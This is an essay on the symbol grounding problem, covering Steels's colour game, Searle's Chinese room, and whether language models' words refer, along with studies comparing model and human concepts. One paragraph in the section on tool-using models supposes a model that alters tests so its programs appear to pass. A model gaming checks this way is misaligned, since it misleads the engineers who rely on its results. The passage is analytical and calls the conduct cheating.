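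In *Language and the game of life*, Harnad (2005) objects that colours are not typical of classes in general, and that there is more to language than naming. He thinks language evolved because it let people acquire new classes by instruction, as in his zebra example, not because it let people looking at the same objects tell each other which one they had in mind. This seems right about language, and it shows how little of language the colour game covers, but it doesn't show that the robots' colour words are meaningless. Cangelosi, in *Solutions and Open Challenges for the Symbol Grounding Problem*, similarly concludes that the step from words tied to things to words related to other words needs the most research. Steels mentions later experiments in which agents developed some grammar and words for spatial relations that took the other robot's point of view into account.

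### The sense in which Steels thinks the problem is solved

Steels thinks Searle's argument makes sense only as a claim that computers can't produce their own meanings. In the early 1970s, a robot called Shakey could obey a command to go into the next room and approach the big pyramid in the corner. But its designers had worked out what "big" and "pyramid" should mean to it and programmed the connections by hand. Later robots learned from examples how to apply words, but people chose the examples and took the words from a human language. Steels doesn't think either approach solves the symbol grounding problem.

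In the colour game, the agents, not people, supply both the words and the classes. Steels says the symbol grounding problem is solved in the sense that researchers now understand enough to build groups of agents that develop their own symbols and ground them in their interactions with the world and each other. He tests this by whether the agents get better at the game. He limits the claim to words that a system could apply by perception, which excludes "serendipity" and "holy water". He offers no evidence that human languages developed in the same way.

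This is a reasonable claim about mechanisms, but elsewhere in the chapter Steels sets a higher standard. He discusses a four-year-old girl's drawing of a double-decker bus. She drew the conductor in the middle, probably because getting a ticket was important to her, and made the windows bigger towards the front, where children like to sit. Steels says the problem is solved only if we understand, at least in principle, how individuals choose the meanings they find worth representing.

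Steels's robots distinguish two blues because people wrote a game that requires it. In the discussion printed after the chapter, the neuroscientist Friedemann Pulvermüller asked what the agents gain by using words in the same way. Steels answered that otherwise their communication would fail. That is true, but failed communication only changes some of a robot's scores.

Steels also rejects Searle's view that meaning depends on the right biological material, and compares meaning to money. When the euro replaced the franc and the lira overnight, trade continued, because money depends on agreements and institutions and not on what coins are made of. But a defender of Searle could accept this example. Coins are money only because people treat them as money, just as Searle thinks a computer's printout has meaning only because people read it. Steels would have to say that the robots themselves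 treat their words as meaningful, and Searle would deny that they can.

Searle could also put a man inside each robot to do its sorting and scoring. As in the Chinese gym, the men's ignorance of colour would prove little about whether the words mean anything to the group as a whole. The group's success at the game doesn't show that they do, either.

Müller (2015), in *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?*, says that Steels's robots are still purely syntactic devices and that they model communication without producing it, just as Searle's simulation of lactation produces no milk. The comparison seems unfair, because one robot's word does get another robot to point at the right sample, so the robots communicate at least in the sense of competent performance.

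Müller distinguishes the easy problem of explaining and reproducing what meaning enables a system to do from the hard problem of how anything physical comes to mean something. He lists Steels's work among the existing answers to the easy problem, and he thinks the hard one involves the conscious experience of understanding. This division leaves little room for states that have content without anyone being conscious of it, and a supporter of Steels might reasonably claim that the robots' classes are such states.

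### Zero semantical commitment

In *Solving the Symbol Grounding Problem*, published three years before Steels announced that the problem was solved, Taddeo and Floridi reviewed eight proposed solutions and rejected them all. They said that any solution must satisfy a "zero semantical commitment condition". A machine may start with sensors, memory and ways of learning, but not with any meanings, and nobody may supply meanings from outside. Otherwise the proposal would assume what it was supposed to explain.

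Taddeo and Floridi easily found outside help in some of the proposals. A robotic head called Kismet learned the word "green" from a trainer who showed it a green object and said the word. A program called CLARION learned from rewards and punishments, but its programmer had decided what counted as success. Harnad's networks need somebody to provide the correct answers. Taddeo and Floridi add that networks trained without labels fail too, because they have built-in biases and a person has to check whether their groups make sense.

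They also reject Rosenstein and Cohen's method, because the programmer supplied the coordinate system in which the robot's program recorded distance against time. This seems too strict, since a coordinate system is a way of storing numbers and the condition allows a machine its own computational resources. If a data format counts as a meaning, it is hard to see how any program could meet the condition.

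The review included Paul Vogt's version of the guessing game, but Steels's own experiments were not among the eight. Taddeo and Floridi object that Vogt assumes his robots use symbols meaningfully once they can construct them. They also argue that the game can only help robots share meanings they already have. They compare adding robots to adding more people trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary.

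The first objection is fair, since Vogt states the assumption openly. The dictionary comparison fits the colour game less well, because the agents there get information from samples as well as from each other, and their conversations change their classes.

A better objection of this kind concerns pointing. The hearer's answer is useful only because the speaker's program treats pointing as picking out a sample, so the game starts with one sign that already refers to something. In *Symbol Grounding in Computational Systems*, Müller (2009) mentions a Wittgensteinian argument that pointing is always ambiguous, since someone who points at a cat might be pointing at the cat, a flea or a colour. In the colour game, the script removes this ambiguity by restricting the choice to the samples on the table. Steels could reply that the robots need only one routine to move an arm towards a place and another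 to detect which place it was, and that neither requires any understanding of pointing. But the people who wrote the script did understand pointing, and they made the two routines fit together.

### A robot without goals

In *A Praxical Solution of the Symbol Grounding Problem* (2007), Taddeo and Floridi imagine a robot called FOTOC, made of two connected machines. The first moves around a laboratory and detects light and dark places, and each kind of action or perception puts it into a particular internal state. The second reads these states in less detail, so a left turn of 32 degrees may register only as a left turn. It pairs each new state with an arbitrary symbol, stores the pair, and produces the same symbol whenever it reads a state of that kind again. At this stage, the symbol's meaning is the internal state.

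They stress that the robot's purposes play no part in this. On Wittgenstein's later view, by contrast, the word "slab" gets its meaning from its use in a shared activity, as when a builder says it to get his assistant to bring one. Taddeo and Floridi think such an activity already requires agents with purposes and a common means of communication, so an account that starts from one violates their condition. The same objection would apply to Steels, since another page on the Talking Heads website, *How do words get their meanings?*, describes the project's approach as Wittgensteinian.

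Müller argues that their own solution fails. If FOTOC has goals, so that some pairings are better for it than others, somebody must have given it those goals, which he thinks violates the condition. If it has no goals, its pairings can't succeed or fail. It is then like a sunflower turning towards the sun, and there is no reason to call its states meanings.

The second possibility also makes error impossible. Suppose someone tapes over FOTOC's light sensors in a bright room. The first machine enters its "dark" state and the second produces the usual symbol for it. The symbol means that state, and the robot is in it, so the robot has made no mistake. Taddeo and Floridi say that even an action the robot performs incorrectly provides the meaning of its symbol. This avoids relying on goals, but the resulting symbols don't represent whether the room is dark.

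They use Hebb's rule, under which connections grow stronger the more they are active together, and simulated evolution to explain how the robots could come to use their symbols consistently. In their example, some parts of the environment give more energy to robots that follow the rule. But in 2005 they had rejected a similar appeal to evolution on behalf of CLARION, because a programmer would have to choose the environment and the measure of fitness. They reply that in their version each robot competes only with others nearby, and no central standard selects the winners. Somebody still has to decide where the extra energy goes in a simulation, though perhaps nobody would need to arrange this in nature.

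No animal obviously meets the condition either. A bird born with an alarm call has a built-in resource, and one that learns the call from other birds gets it from outside. Children learn most of their words from people who already understand them. Müller points out that an animal species develops meaningful signals over many generations, through the kind of inherited and external resources that the condition seems to forbid.

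Taddeo and Floridi could answer that they are asking how meaning began, not whether each bird or child starts from nothing. They would be right that an explanation of the first meanings can't assume earlier ones. But on this reading, the condition applies to explanations, not to machines. A robot could have meaningful states even though its engineers helped it a good deal, just as a child can understand a word her mother taught her. The help would only make the robot a poor example for explaining where meaning originally came from.

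### A standard or a habit

Taddeo and Floridi require communication between agents because they want to avoid Wittgenstein's problem of a private language. Roughly, if only one agent uses a word and nothing else can show that it has used the word wrongly, then whatever seems right to the agent is right, and we can't speak of correct use. A second agent might change this, because the two can disagree.

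In a single round of the colour game, the hearer is right if it points to the sample the speaker had already chosen, and wrong if it doesn't. This standard applies only to the pointing. The agents who used "wabado" for "far left" and "small" also found the right shape, so a successful round doesn't show that both agents used the word correctly.

Agreement across a population looks more promising. Suppose 19 agents use "bolima" for blue, one uses it for green, and partners meet at random. The agent that uses it for green disagrees with every partner, while each of the others disagrees with only one partner in 19. Its score for green as the meaning of "bolima" will fall until it adopts the common use, much as a child stops calling tigers cats when people correct her.

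However, suppose ten agents use the word for blue and ten for green. Each agent has 9 possible partners that share its use and 10 that don't. One use will probably gain a lead by chance and spread to everyone. It would be strange to say that the ten agents that switched had been mistaken all along. Yet they adjust their scores by the same rules as the single odd agent did, and nothing in their programs distinguishes being wrong from being outnumbered.

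Müller uses Wittgenstein's distinction between following a rule, which requires understanding it, and merely acting in accordance with it. A vending machine acts in accordance with a rule when it takes coins and delivers a can, but it doesn't understand the rule. On this view, Steels's agents share a habit that we can describe as a rule, but they don't follow one. Steels could reply that a human convention is not much more than a shared habit. If all English speakers began to use "blue" for what they now call green, "blue" would mean green, and no authority could tell them they were wrong.

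This reply works for colour words, but the correct use of many other words depends on more than what everybody says. Müller's example is "gold", which doesn't refer to fake gold even if nobody has noticed that it's fake. The nature of the metal helps to determine what the word applies to, so everyone could be wrong about a particular piece. In Steels's game, if a new lamp made some green samples look blue to every camera, all the agents would call them "bolima", the hearers would still find the right samples, and no score would fall.

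On Millikan's theory, the robots' use of words is somewhat more than a habit. Words that have led hearers to the right sample get used more often, so they survive because they help the agents that hear them. If "bolima" has survived by leading hearers to blue samples, then a speaker with a faulty camera that uses it for a green one has made a mistake, even though the sample fell within the speaker's own class. The hearer's failure to find the sample can reveal this mistake, whereas the Pioneer's planner had only its own sensor readings to check. But the lamp that makes colors look wrong to every camera remains a problem. Hearers still find the right sample under it, so the word may be about samples that look a certain way to these cameras and not about blue ones.

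Müller asks of Steels's measure of success, "'success' to whom?" A group of foragers could all agree to call a certain mushroom safe and all be ill the next day, and their illness would be evidence that the whole group had misused the word. Steels's robots can't discover a shared mistake in this way, because a sample's colour makes no difference to them as long as they both pick the same sample.

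## Whether a language model's words refer to anything

Steels's robots invented their own words and tied them to colours that their cameras had picked up. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have a complete human vocabulary, but the basic kind has only ever received text. Such a model can write a sensible paragraph about cats, but people disagree about whether "cat" in that paragraph refers to cats or only seems to because we read it that way.

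### How a model comes to treat words alike

A language model divides text into tokens, which are words, parts of words such as "-ing", or punctuation marks. It turns each token into a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and uses the vectors for the text so far to give every possible next token a probability. The training program then looks up which token really came next and adjusts the model to reduce

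loss = −ln p,

where p is the probability the model gave to that token. If p was 0.2, the loss is 1.61. If the model would now give the same token a probability of 0.5, the loss falls to 0.69. The program repeats this over hundreds of billions of words.

Nobody gives the program a list of classes. Words that turn up in similar contexts get similar vectors, because the same predictions tend to work for both. A cruder method that only counts neighbouring words shows why this is possible. Suppose someone counts how often three words occur near three others:

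| Word | Near "fed" | Near "vet" | Near "parked" |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 8 | 6 | 0 |
| dog | 9 | 5 | 1 |
| van | 0 | 0 | 7 |

Each row is a small vector. A common measure of similarity multiplies two rows entry by entry, adds up the results, and divides by the product of the two vectors' lengths. For "cat" and "dog" this gives 102 ÷ (10 × 10.34), or about 0.99, where 1 is the maximum. For "cat" and "van" it gives 0.

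This kind of similarity comes in degrees. As with the cat unit in the image network, a definite class exists only where some part of the model, or a person studying it, treats everything on one side of a boundary the same way.

Suppose somebody replaces each word in the texts with its own made-up word wherever it appears. The counts and similarities stay the same. A program given only the new texts would learn that "wug" is much closer to "blick" than to "tove", but it could not determine that "wug" refers to cats.

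### The octopus

In 2020 the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller used a story about an octopus to argue that nobody could get meaning from the form of language alone. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) retells it. Two English-speaking castaways on neighbouring islands send each other messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A superintelligent octopus that knows no English taps the cable and learns which signals tend to follow which. Then it cuts the cable and answers both people itself. The octopus does not know what a coconut is, and when it sends the signals for "coconut", they seem to mean something only to the castaways.

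The octopus is a better example than Searle's man in one respect, because the man is only part of a larger system, whereas the octopus worked out the patterns itself and has no rule book. A supporter of AI would have to say that a second mind had appeared inside the octopus, which is possible but not very appealing.

Bender and Koller expected the castaways to detect the octopus eventually, for example if one of them asked how to build a coconut catapult. That prediction now looks doubtful because, as Coelho Mollo and Millière point out, language models often give plausible answers to such questions. In their version of the story, the castaways may never notice the change. However, good answers aren't enough to establish what the words refer to.

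Bender and Koller also define meaning as a relation between words and what a speaker intends to communicate. If that is right, a model without intentions can't mean anything by its sentences. Some of its inner states could still be about something, since the brain's calculation of the distance to a cup is about the cup but doesn't express an intention to communicate.

Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that form and meaning are harder to separate than the octopus story suggests. People usually mention events in the order they happened, as in "Veni, vidi, vici", and they put words for closely related things near each other. The patterns in a large body of text therefore reflect some of the structure of the world. In experiments, the relations between models' vectors for colours or cities have partly matched the real relations between those colours or cities.

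A match of this kind isn't enough for reference, as Coelho Mollo and Millière themselves say, because the same structure matches far too many things. The pattern in the table above, two similar things and a different one, also fits two lakes and a mountain. Something has to connect the vectors with cats, dogs and vans in particular.

### Five kinds of grounding

Coelho Mollo and Millière call this the vector grounding problem. A model handles its vectors by doing algebra on their numerical values, just as an older program handled symbols by their shapes. They ask how the vectors could refer to things in the world without relying on anybody's interpretation. They don't claim that language models understand anything or have minds. They think the debate has suffered because people use "grounding" for five different things:

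- Referential grounding connects a representation with the thing it is about, such as "dog" with dogs.
- Sensorimotor grounding connects it with representations of sights, sounds or movements in the same system, such as "football" with kicking.
- Relational grounding connects it with other words, such as "bachelor" with "unmarried".
- Communicative grounding is what two speakers achieve when they check that they have understood each other.
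- Epistemic grounding connects words with a store of information, such as the medical rules in an expert system.

They argue that only referential grounding can solve the problem. If a model links "dog" with a stored image, one still has to explain why the image is about a dog. Two speakers can agree on how to use a word only if they already have states with content, and the entries in a store of information also need a source of meaning. Relations between words don't help much either, because any number of coherent networks of words are possible, and something outside the network must connect one of them to our world. They make an exception for logical words. The meaning of "and" may consist entirely of the inferences it permits, so a model that has learned those inferences may mean by "and" what we mean by it.

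They classify Harnad's solution as sensorimotor grounding and reject it for that reason. This is slightly unfair to Harnad, because his icons were supposed to result from light reflected off a real horse, which would link them causally to horses. But he did not explain why an icon is about the horse rather than the pattern of light, so his proposal needs something more.

### Causes and selection

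In its final form, *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026) sets two conditions for referential grounding, both taken from teleosemantics. A state must carry information about something in the world, and a history of selection must have given it the function of doing so.

The first condition looks easy to meet. People who deal with cats write about them, and their writing shapes the model. This connects the model to cats indirectly, but many of our own connections to things are indirect too. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, yet they can think and talk about it because they have heard or read about it from others. Coelho Mollo and Millière see a language model as another link in this chain of communication.

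Harnad's zebra example suggests a reply. Someone who reads about uranium can make sense of the word using words like "metal" and "heavy", which they already know from handling things. A text-only model has no such words to start from. In a later blog post, Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that the model's complete dependence on other people's contact with the world is a substantial difference from the biological case. How much this matters depends on whether everyone who uses words needs some direct contact with the world, or whether it is enough that somebody in the community has it. The uranium case doesn't decide this, because everyone in it has direct contact with many things other than uranium.

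The second condition is harder, because a model's immediate task is to predict text. If the text comes from a website that says the earth is flat, a model that continues it with similar claims has done that task well. The model's states don't need to track the earth's shape to meet this standard.

Most chatbots, however, are trained further through preference tuning, in which people compare pairs of answers and say which is better. One method uses their choices to train a second program to predict what people would prefer, then adjusts the language model to score well with that program. Another method directly makes the preferred answers more probable. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that if people prefer accurate answers, the training keeps inner states that carry information about the facts, because those states help to produce accurate answers. A tuned model that says something false has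 then failed at one of its own functions, and so has misrepresented something, even if it isn't right very often.

The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod finds it odd that a procedure as minor as preference tuning should determine whether a model has intentionality, since models are already impressive without the tuning. Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that being impressive is different from having content, and that simple animals have states with content. This answers the objection as Grindrod put it, but preference tuning covers only some subjects, so even if the argument works, the tuning may give content to only some of a model's states.

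### What the raters reward

A more serious problem is that raters reward answers they believe. Suppose they judge answers to 100 questions and know the truth about 90 of them, but share a popular misconception about the other 10. They will approve 90 answers from a model whose states track the facts, and all 100 from a model whose states track the raters' beliefs. Training therefore seems to select for tracking the raters' beliefs. If so, when a model repeats their misconception, its states are doing what they were selected to do.

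Coelho Mollo and Millière could say that accuracy is the function because the engineers asked the raters to reward it. But then the content depends partly on what the engineers wanted, and Coelho Mollo and Millière hoped to avoid that kind of dependence. The difficulty doesn't arise when evolution shapes a forager's response to a poisonous mushroom, because the mushroom harms the forager whatever anyone believes about it.

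They also say in a footnote that worries about exactly which content a state has are misguided once we treat theories of content as scientific explanations. This seems too quick, because their blog post says that a good theory should explain how error is possible, and the two readings disagree about when the model is in error. The two readings also lead to different predictions. If engineers replaced the raters with people who had a different misconception and continued training, a state that tracked raters' beliefs should change to match the new raters' beliefs.

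Coelho Mollo and Millière argue more tentatively that predicting text can sometimes be enough for a model's words to refer to things. Any situation can be described in many ways, so a model can often predict text more efficiently by keeping track of the situation than by memorising sentences. Their best example is Othello-GPT, a network that learned to predict moves in the board game Othello from written records of games. Researchers found that its inner activity encoded whether each square was empty, held a piece of the player whose turn it was, or held an opponent's piece. When they altered this activity as if a piece had changed sides, the network's predictions changed to fit the new position.

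This is good evidence that the network uses information about the position, but it is less clear that the information is about anything outside the records. If a program had generated the records, there might never have been a physical board. Coelho Mollo and Millière can say that the state represents a position in a game, since a game can exist without a physical board. They can't give that answer for cats, which are physical things. They also accept that ordinary text rarely has rules as strict as Othello's, and they expect text prediction to ground a model's states only in limited areas.

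### Pictures and recordings

Newer models also take in images, but Harnad does not think that pictures of cats connect the word "cat" with cats. In his view, adding pictures only turns the Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary into a dictionary with images. The learner can now match a character with a picture, but she still has no contact with the things in the pictures.

Coelho Mollo and Millière reach a similar conclusion with a thought experiment. They imagine a "sensorigraph", an implant that records everything a person perceives and does from birth. Engineers collect recordings from millions of people and train a network to predict what comes next. The network would link the word "dog" with the sight of dogs, the sound of barking and the movements of throwing a ball. It would have full sensorimotor grounding, but it would only be predicting recordings, much as a language model predicts text.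 They grant that the recordings would contain far more information about the world than text does.

CLIP is a real model with a much more modest version of this training. It learns to match each picture in a batch with its caption. Coelho Mollo and Millière doubt that this gives CLIP's states the function of tracking anything in the world, because CLIP only has to find the right pairs. If someone has captioned a picture of a fox "cat", the training rewards CLIP for matching the two.

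But a model whose raters are mistaken also does well by repeating their mistake. Caption writers usually try to describe what is in the picture, just as raters usually try to choose the true answer, so it is hard to see why tuning should connect a model's words to the world in a way that captions cannot. One difference is that raters may be told explicitly to reward the truth. If that is what matters, then the connection depends largely on the intentions of the people who run the training.

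Giving a language model a robot body doesn't automatically make its words refer either. In a system called SayCan, a language model turned requests such as "bring me an apple" into steps for a robot to carry out, but the robot's successes and failures did not change the model. In 2020, researchers trained a simulated agent to learn names, such as "dax", for unfamiliar objects, and rewarded it for picking up the object named. Coelho Mollo and Millière think this agent clearly achieved referential grounding, though only to things in its virtual world. In their view, grounding depends on whether getting things right shaped a system's internal states, and the SayCan robot's body did not help shape the language model's states.

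### Borrowed meaning

Other philosophers look at the same chain from cats to authors to models and conclude that the meaning stays with the authors. Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, argue that language models avoid the symbol grounding problem rather than solve it, by using content that people have already grounded.

They compare two ways of answering a question. A person can consult reliable texts and interpret them. Alternatively, she can type the question into a model and interpret its output. Let h be her situation, including what she already knows and what she wants to find out. The model's answer is sound if

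P_AI(h) ⊆ P_human(h),

which means that every claim she gets from the model is one that a well-informed person could have got from the texts. Otherwise the model has hallucinated. Suppose the texts say that a certain mushroom is poisonous and has white gills. If the model says only that it is poisonous, the answer is sound. If it adds that the mushroom grows in Chile, and nothing in the texts supports this, it has hallucinated even if the claim happens to be true. And if the texts are wrong about the poison, the model can repeat their mistake without hallucinating.

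This usefully describes when a model is a reliable guide to human knowledge, but it can't show that the model's words lack meaning of their own, because they define the step from the model's output to claims about the world as the user's interpretation. They also say that people have a direct connection with the world through experience and the model doesn't. A text-only model does lack this connection, but the uranium example was meant to show that a speaker can refer to something without it.

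Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, raises a more specific objection to the appeal to selection. Teleosemantics is convincing for a frog because a frog that keeps snapping at shadows goes hungry. A language model is selected for producing acceptable language, and Cojocariu says it borrows its connection with the world from the people who rate its answers rather than establishing its own. This fits the problem of the mistaken raters, since the model's connection to the facts depends on what the raters believe.

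He also argues that language can't explain grounding, because every explanation is just another description. That doesn't follow, since a description of digestion can still explain how a stomach works.

*Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (June 2026) takes a position between the two sides. It proposes studying a model's "referential profiles" instead of asking whether its words hook onto things. These profiles are patterns in how people use words to deal with things, which a model learns from language and stores as numbers. The world shapes what people do, which shapes their language, and that language shapes the model through its training data. Researchers can find some of the resulting patterns inside a model and change its output by altering them. But the grounding still comes from human practice, and the paper says that a model's reference, "if it exists", is derivative.

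A meaning can be called derivative because it continues to depend on other people or because it originally came from them. The sign "%" is derivative in the first sense, since it would be just a mark if everybody forgot the convention. A child's word "dog" is derivative in the second sense if she learned it from her mother, but it would still mean dog to her if her mother forgot it. Coelho Mollo and Millière rely on this difference when they say that the question is whether a model's states have meaning of their own, not how they came to have it. Referential profiles trace a history that is compatible with either kind of dependence. To show that a model's states are like the child's word rather than the percent sign, one would have to find something they do that can succeed or fail without a reader, which is difficult when the model only produces text for people to read.

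### The Chinese room with a language model in it

Floridi and colleagues cite Searle's Chinese room as a warning against confusing how a system manipulates symbols with what its output means. Wolfgang Stegemann makes a similar point in a comment on Coelho Mollo and Millière's blog post. He writes that a thermometer's reading varies with the temperature although the thermometer understands nothing, and that adding more complicated causes "changes nothing in principle".

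In principle, the man in the room could run a language model by hand. He would look up the numbers for each token, multiply and add according to his instructions, and copy out the resulting token. Large models can have more than 100 billion adjustable numbers. If he did one multiplication for each of 100 billion numbers, at one per second, a single token would take him about 3,200 years. As before, he would not understand the answer, but that would not show that nothing else understood it.

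A person gave "hamburger" its meaning in Schank's program, but no engineer wrote a rule for hamburgers into a language model. A defender of Searle must now say that the meaning comes from the people who read the output and from millions of authors, most of whom did not know they were contributing to a program. This position is still reasonable, but it is harder to say that a programmer assigned the meanings.

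Coelho Mollo and Millière largely set the Chinese room aside. They think Searle was asking about understanding, which he never explained, while they ask only whether a model's states are about things. In the 2023 version of their paper, they add that people have probably written too much about the room.

Yet they partly accept Searle's complaint against strong AI, that running the right program isn't enough for a system's states to be about anything. They imagine a model that has only learned to predict text but, by coincidence, ends up with exactly the same weights as a model that has also had preference tuning. On their view, any states that owe their content to the tuning have that content only in the second model, even though both models would give the same answers. They disagree with Searle about what else a system needs. They require a history of selection, while he requires the causal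 powers of a brain.

### Models that use tools

Many language models can now search for information, run programs, change files or control equipment. Appealing to these abilities looks like a new form of the robot reply. Searle's answer to that reply still works against the claim that the program is enough for understanding, because the results of a search or a command reach the model as more tokens.

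Tools weaken the objection that a model is connected to things only through human descriptions. Suppose a model gives a command to delete a file called "notes" and then asks for a list of files. If the command failed, "notes" will still be on the list, whether or not a person ever reads it. The model's use of the word "notes" can therefore affect the file, and the state of the file can affect what the model does next. This makes the case that the model's words refer to things stronger for files than for cats, which it knows about only from what people have written or photographed.

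Coelho Mollo and Millière's standard requires that a model's states survived training because they led to successful actions. Connecting a finished model to tools therefore isn't enough, for the same reason that SayCan's robot didn't help. They think models that control robots are beginning to meet the standard, such as Google's Gemini Robotics, whose training combines images, language, the robot's own position and records of its movements. How such training works matters a good deal, because a robot that only learns to copy recorded movements is close to the network that predicted sensorigraph recordings, while one whose states change when it fails to pick up a cup is closer to the agent that learned "dax".

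Even then, people usually decide what counts as success. Suppose engineers reward a model for writing programs that pass certain tests, and the model learns to alter the tests. The reward goes up although the programs still don't work. Similarly, the Pioneer's planner would have registered success if tape had covered its gripper's beams. If training keeps rewarding altered tests, the states it selects may be about passing tests and not about working programs. An engineer would call this cheating because the model fails by the engineer's standard, although it doesn't fail by the standard used in training.

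It is also unclear which part of such a system would have the content. Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether the content belongs to the language model, to a part that makes plans, or to the whole system of model, memory and tools operating over time. A supporter of the systems reply will choose the whole system, but the answer may differ from state to state because the parts can have separate histories.

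If any of these states have content, that content may not match the words we would use to describe it. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that a model's content may be partly or wholly alien, because training rewards the model for doing things that no animal has had to do. A state that helps a model write true sentences about cats could be about a feature of the world that people have never needed a word for.

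## How the classes formed by language models compare with human ones

Researchers can look for alien content in a language model by comparing how the model and people sort the same things. Psychologists have studied the classes people form for decades, and researchers can give many of the same tasks to a model. Similar sorting wouldn't show that a model means what we mean by a word, but it would make the model's classes look less alien.

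### Picking the odd one out

In one of these tasks, a person sees three objects and picks the one least like the other two. Whether people pair two objects depends on the third. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019) gives the example of a tomato and milk, which people might pair if the third object is a table, but perhaps not if it is wine.

Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) gave the task to two models in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*. ChatGPT-3.5 could not process images, so it received the name and a short description of each object, while Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 received photographs. The 1,854 everyday objects can form about 1.06 billion sets of three, and each model judged 4.7 million of them. More than 12,000 people had already judged the same sets for an earlier project.

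The researchers then used a program to find a short list of dimensions that would explain the choices. It gives every object a weight of zero or more on each dimension. To get the similarity s of two objects, it multiplies their weights on each dimension and adds up the results. For objects A, B and C, the probability that C is the odd one out is

e^s(A,B) ÷ [e^s(A,B) + e^s(A,C) + e^s(B,C)].

Here are some invented weights:

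| Object | Food | Drink | Furniture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Milk | 1 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Wine | 0.5 | 2 | 0 |
| Table | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The tomato and the milk have a similarity of 1.5, and neither has anything in common with the table, so the table is the odd one out with a probability of 69%. If wine replaces the table, milk and wine have a similarity of 3.5, and the tomato becomes the odd one out with a probability of 83%. The program adjusts the weights to fit the choices, starting without any dimensions like "food". People name the dimensions afterwards by looking at the objects with the highest weights, much as researchers found and named the cat unit in the 2012 image network.

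Du and colleagues kept 66 dimensions for each model, the same number as for people. The dimensions predicted 56.7% of ChatGPT's choices on new sets and 63.4% of Gemini's, compared with a third by guessing. These figures show how well the dimensions summarise each model's own choices, not how closely the models agree with people. Correlation with human dimensions is a better measure of agreement, and it was strong for 31 of ChatGPT's dimensions and 42 of Gemini's. The researchers also used the dimensions to sort 1,112 of the objects into 18 familiar classes that nobody had mentioned in the task. They got 83.4% right with ChatGPT's dimensions, 78.3% with Gemini's and 87.1% with people's.

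The main differences concerned appearance. People had separate dimensions for red, white and black, while ChatGPT had none for colour. ChatGPT drew some finer distinctions than people did between kinds of thing, such as livestock and wild animals.

This is good evidence that the two models sorted objects much as people do. However, ChatGPT's descriptions came from sources like dictionaries and Wikipedia, and dictionary definitions often name an object's class, such as "fruit" for a tomato. That can't explain Gemini's choices, because it saw photographs. But both models had learned from human writing, which already sorts the world into classes like animals, food and vehicles. The classes they formed are therefore probably largely ours, even though nobody gave them a list.

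The man in Searle's Chinese room could make all 4.7 million choices by following a program, and they would yield the same dimensions even if he didn't know that any of the symbols had to do with tomatoes. Du and colleagues also found that the models' dimensions partly matched activity in areas of the human brain that respond to faces, bodies and scenes. A defender of Searle can accept this finding too, because a model's dimensions could match brain activity without the model having the brain's power to produce understanding.

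Both models are several generations old. Du and colleagues also gave GPT-4 the task, but only on 2,171 sets because of the cost, and its answers still differed notably from people's. *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026) still uses the task, giving it to models that accept images as part of an attempt to make them more humanlike.

### Words for what people sense and do

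The missing colours fit a wider pattern. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, had models rate about 4,442 English words on 18 scales. For "flower", a model would rate how pleasant it is, how much people experience it by smell, and how much they experience it through actions of the torso. The researchers compared four models in detail: GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, whose ratings they collected in the middle of 2023, and Google's PaLM 2 and Gemini 1.0 Pro. They then checked whether a model agreed with a person any less than two people agreed with each other. The table gives the number of comparisons in which they found no good evidence that it did:

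| What the scales measure | All four models | GPT-4 alone |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion, size, ease of imagining and the like | 16 of 28 | 7 of 7 |
| The senses | 4 of 24 | 4 of 6 |
| Movement | 2 of 20 | 2 of 5 |

On the senses and movement, no model except GPT-4 ever did as well as another person would.

Xu and colleagues think that training on images helps. Unlike GPT-3.5 and PaLM, GPT-4 and Gemini had learned from images as well as text, and their gains over the earlier models were largest on the scales closely linked with vision. For GPT-4, the strength of a scale's link with vision explained about 70% of the variation in improvement across scales. But GPT-4 probably differs from GPT-3.5 in many other ways, and the researchers could not see how either company had trained its models. They also report that DeepSeek-V3, a newer model that takes only text, performed about as well as GPT-4. If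 it does equally well on the visual scales, images may matter less than the comparison suggests.

The models at first answered that they had no body to experience anything with, so the researchers asked instead how far "human beings" experience each thing. A good score therefore shows that a model can predict what people say about their senses. Someone blind from birth can do some of this for colours, and she means red by "red" even if her ratings differ from other people's. So the ratings are evidence about how much of our sensory life gets into text, but they don't show what a model's words refer to. A defender of Searle could accept even a perfect score, since the man in the Chinese room could also give correct ratings of smells he had never connected with the characters.

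More recent models still differ from people on some tasks. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) repeated two experiments in which people had listed the properties of things, this time with 21 frontier and open models, and found a large and consistent difference from people for abstract words. This is compatible with GPT-4's good ratings for emotion, because a model could sensibly rate how exciting "justice" is and still leave out feelings when choosing which properties to list. The same study found inner features related to the senses, bodily states and social life in Google's Gemma models, so those models seem to contain some of the relevant information.

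Models that accept images can also judge appearance well. Sanders, Dickson and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space*, asked such models to compare natural objects in pairs and judge how similar they were. The main dimensions behind the models' answers corresponded closely to those behind human perception. We can therefore infer little about models in general from ChatGPT-3.5's lack of colour dimensions.

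Language models have learned from far more text than anybody could read. To get closer to a child's situation, Wai Keen Vong and colleagues in 2024 trained a network on 61 hours of video from a camera that one child sometimes wore on his head between the ages of 6 and 25 months, with transcripts of what people said around him. The network learned to match frames from the video with the words spoken at about the same time, much as CLIP matches pictures with captions. When given a word such as "ball" and four pictures, it chose the right picture 61.6% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

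This shows that a fairly simple learning method can connect some words with sights from a small part of one child's life. The network is also a better candidate for reference than a text-only model, because the ball affected the camera directly, without an author describing it. But the child turned his head towards things that interested him, while the network only received the recording. It had no use for a ball, and learning a pattern of pixels that usually appears with balls would have met its training objective just as well. For Searle, the recording would be more input that the network processes without understanding, like symbols on a ticker tape.

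### Robins and penguins

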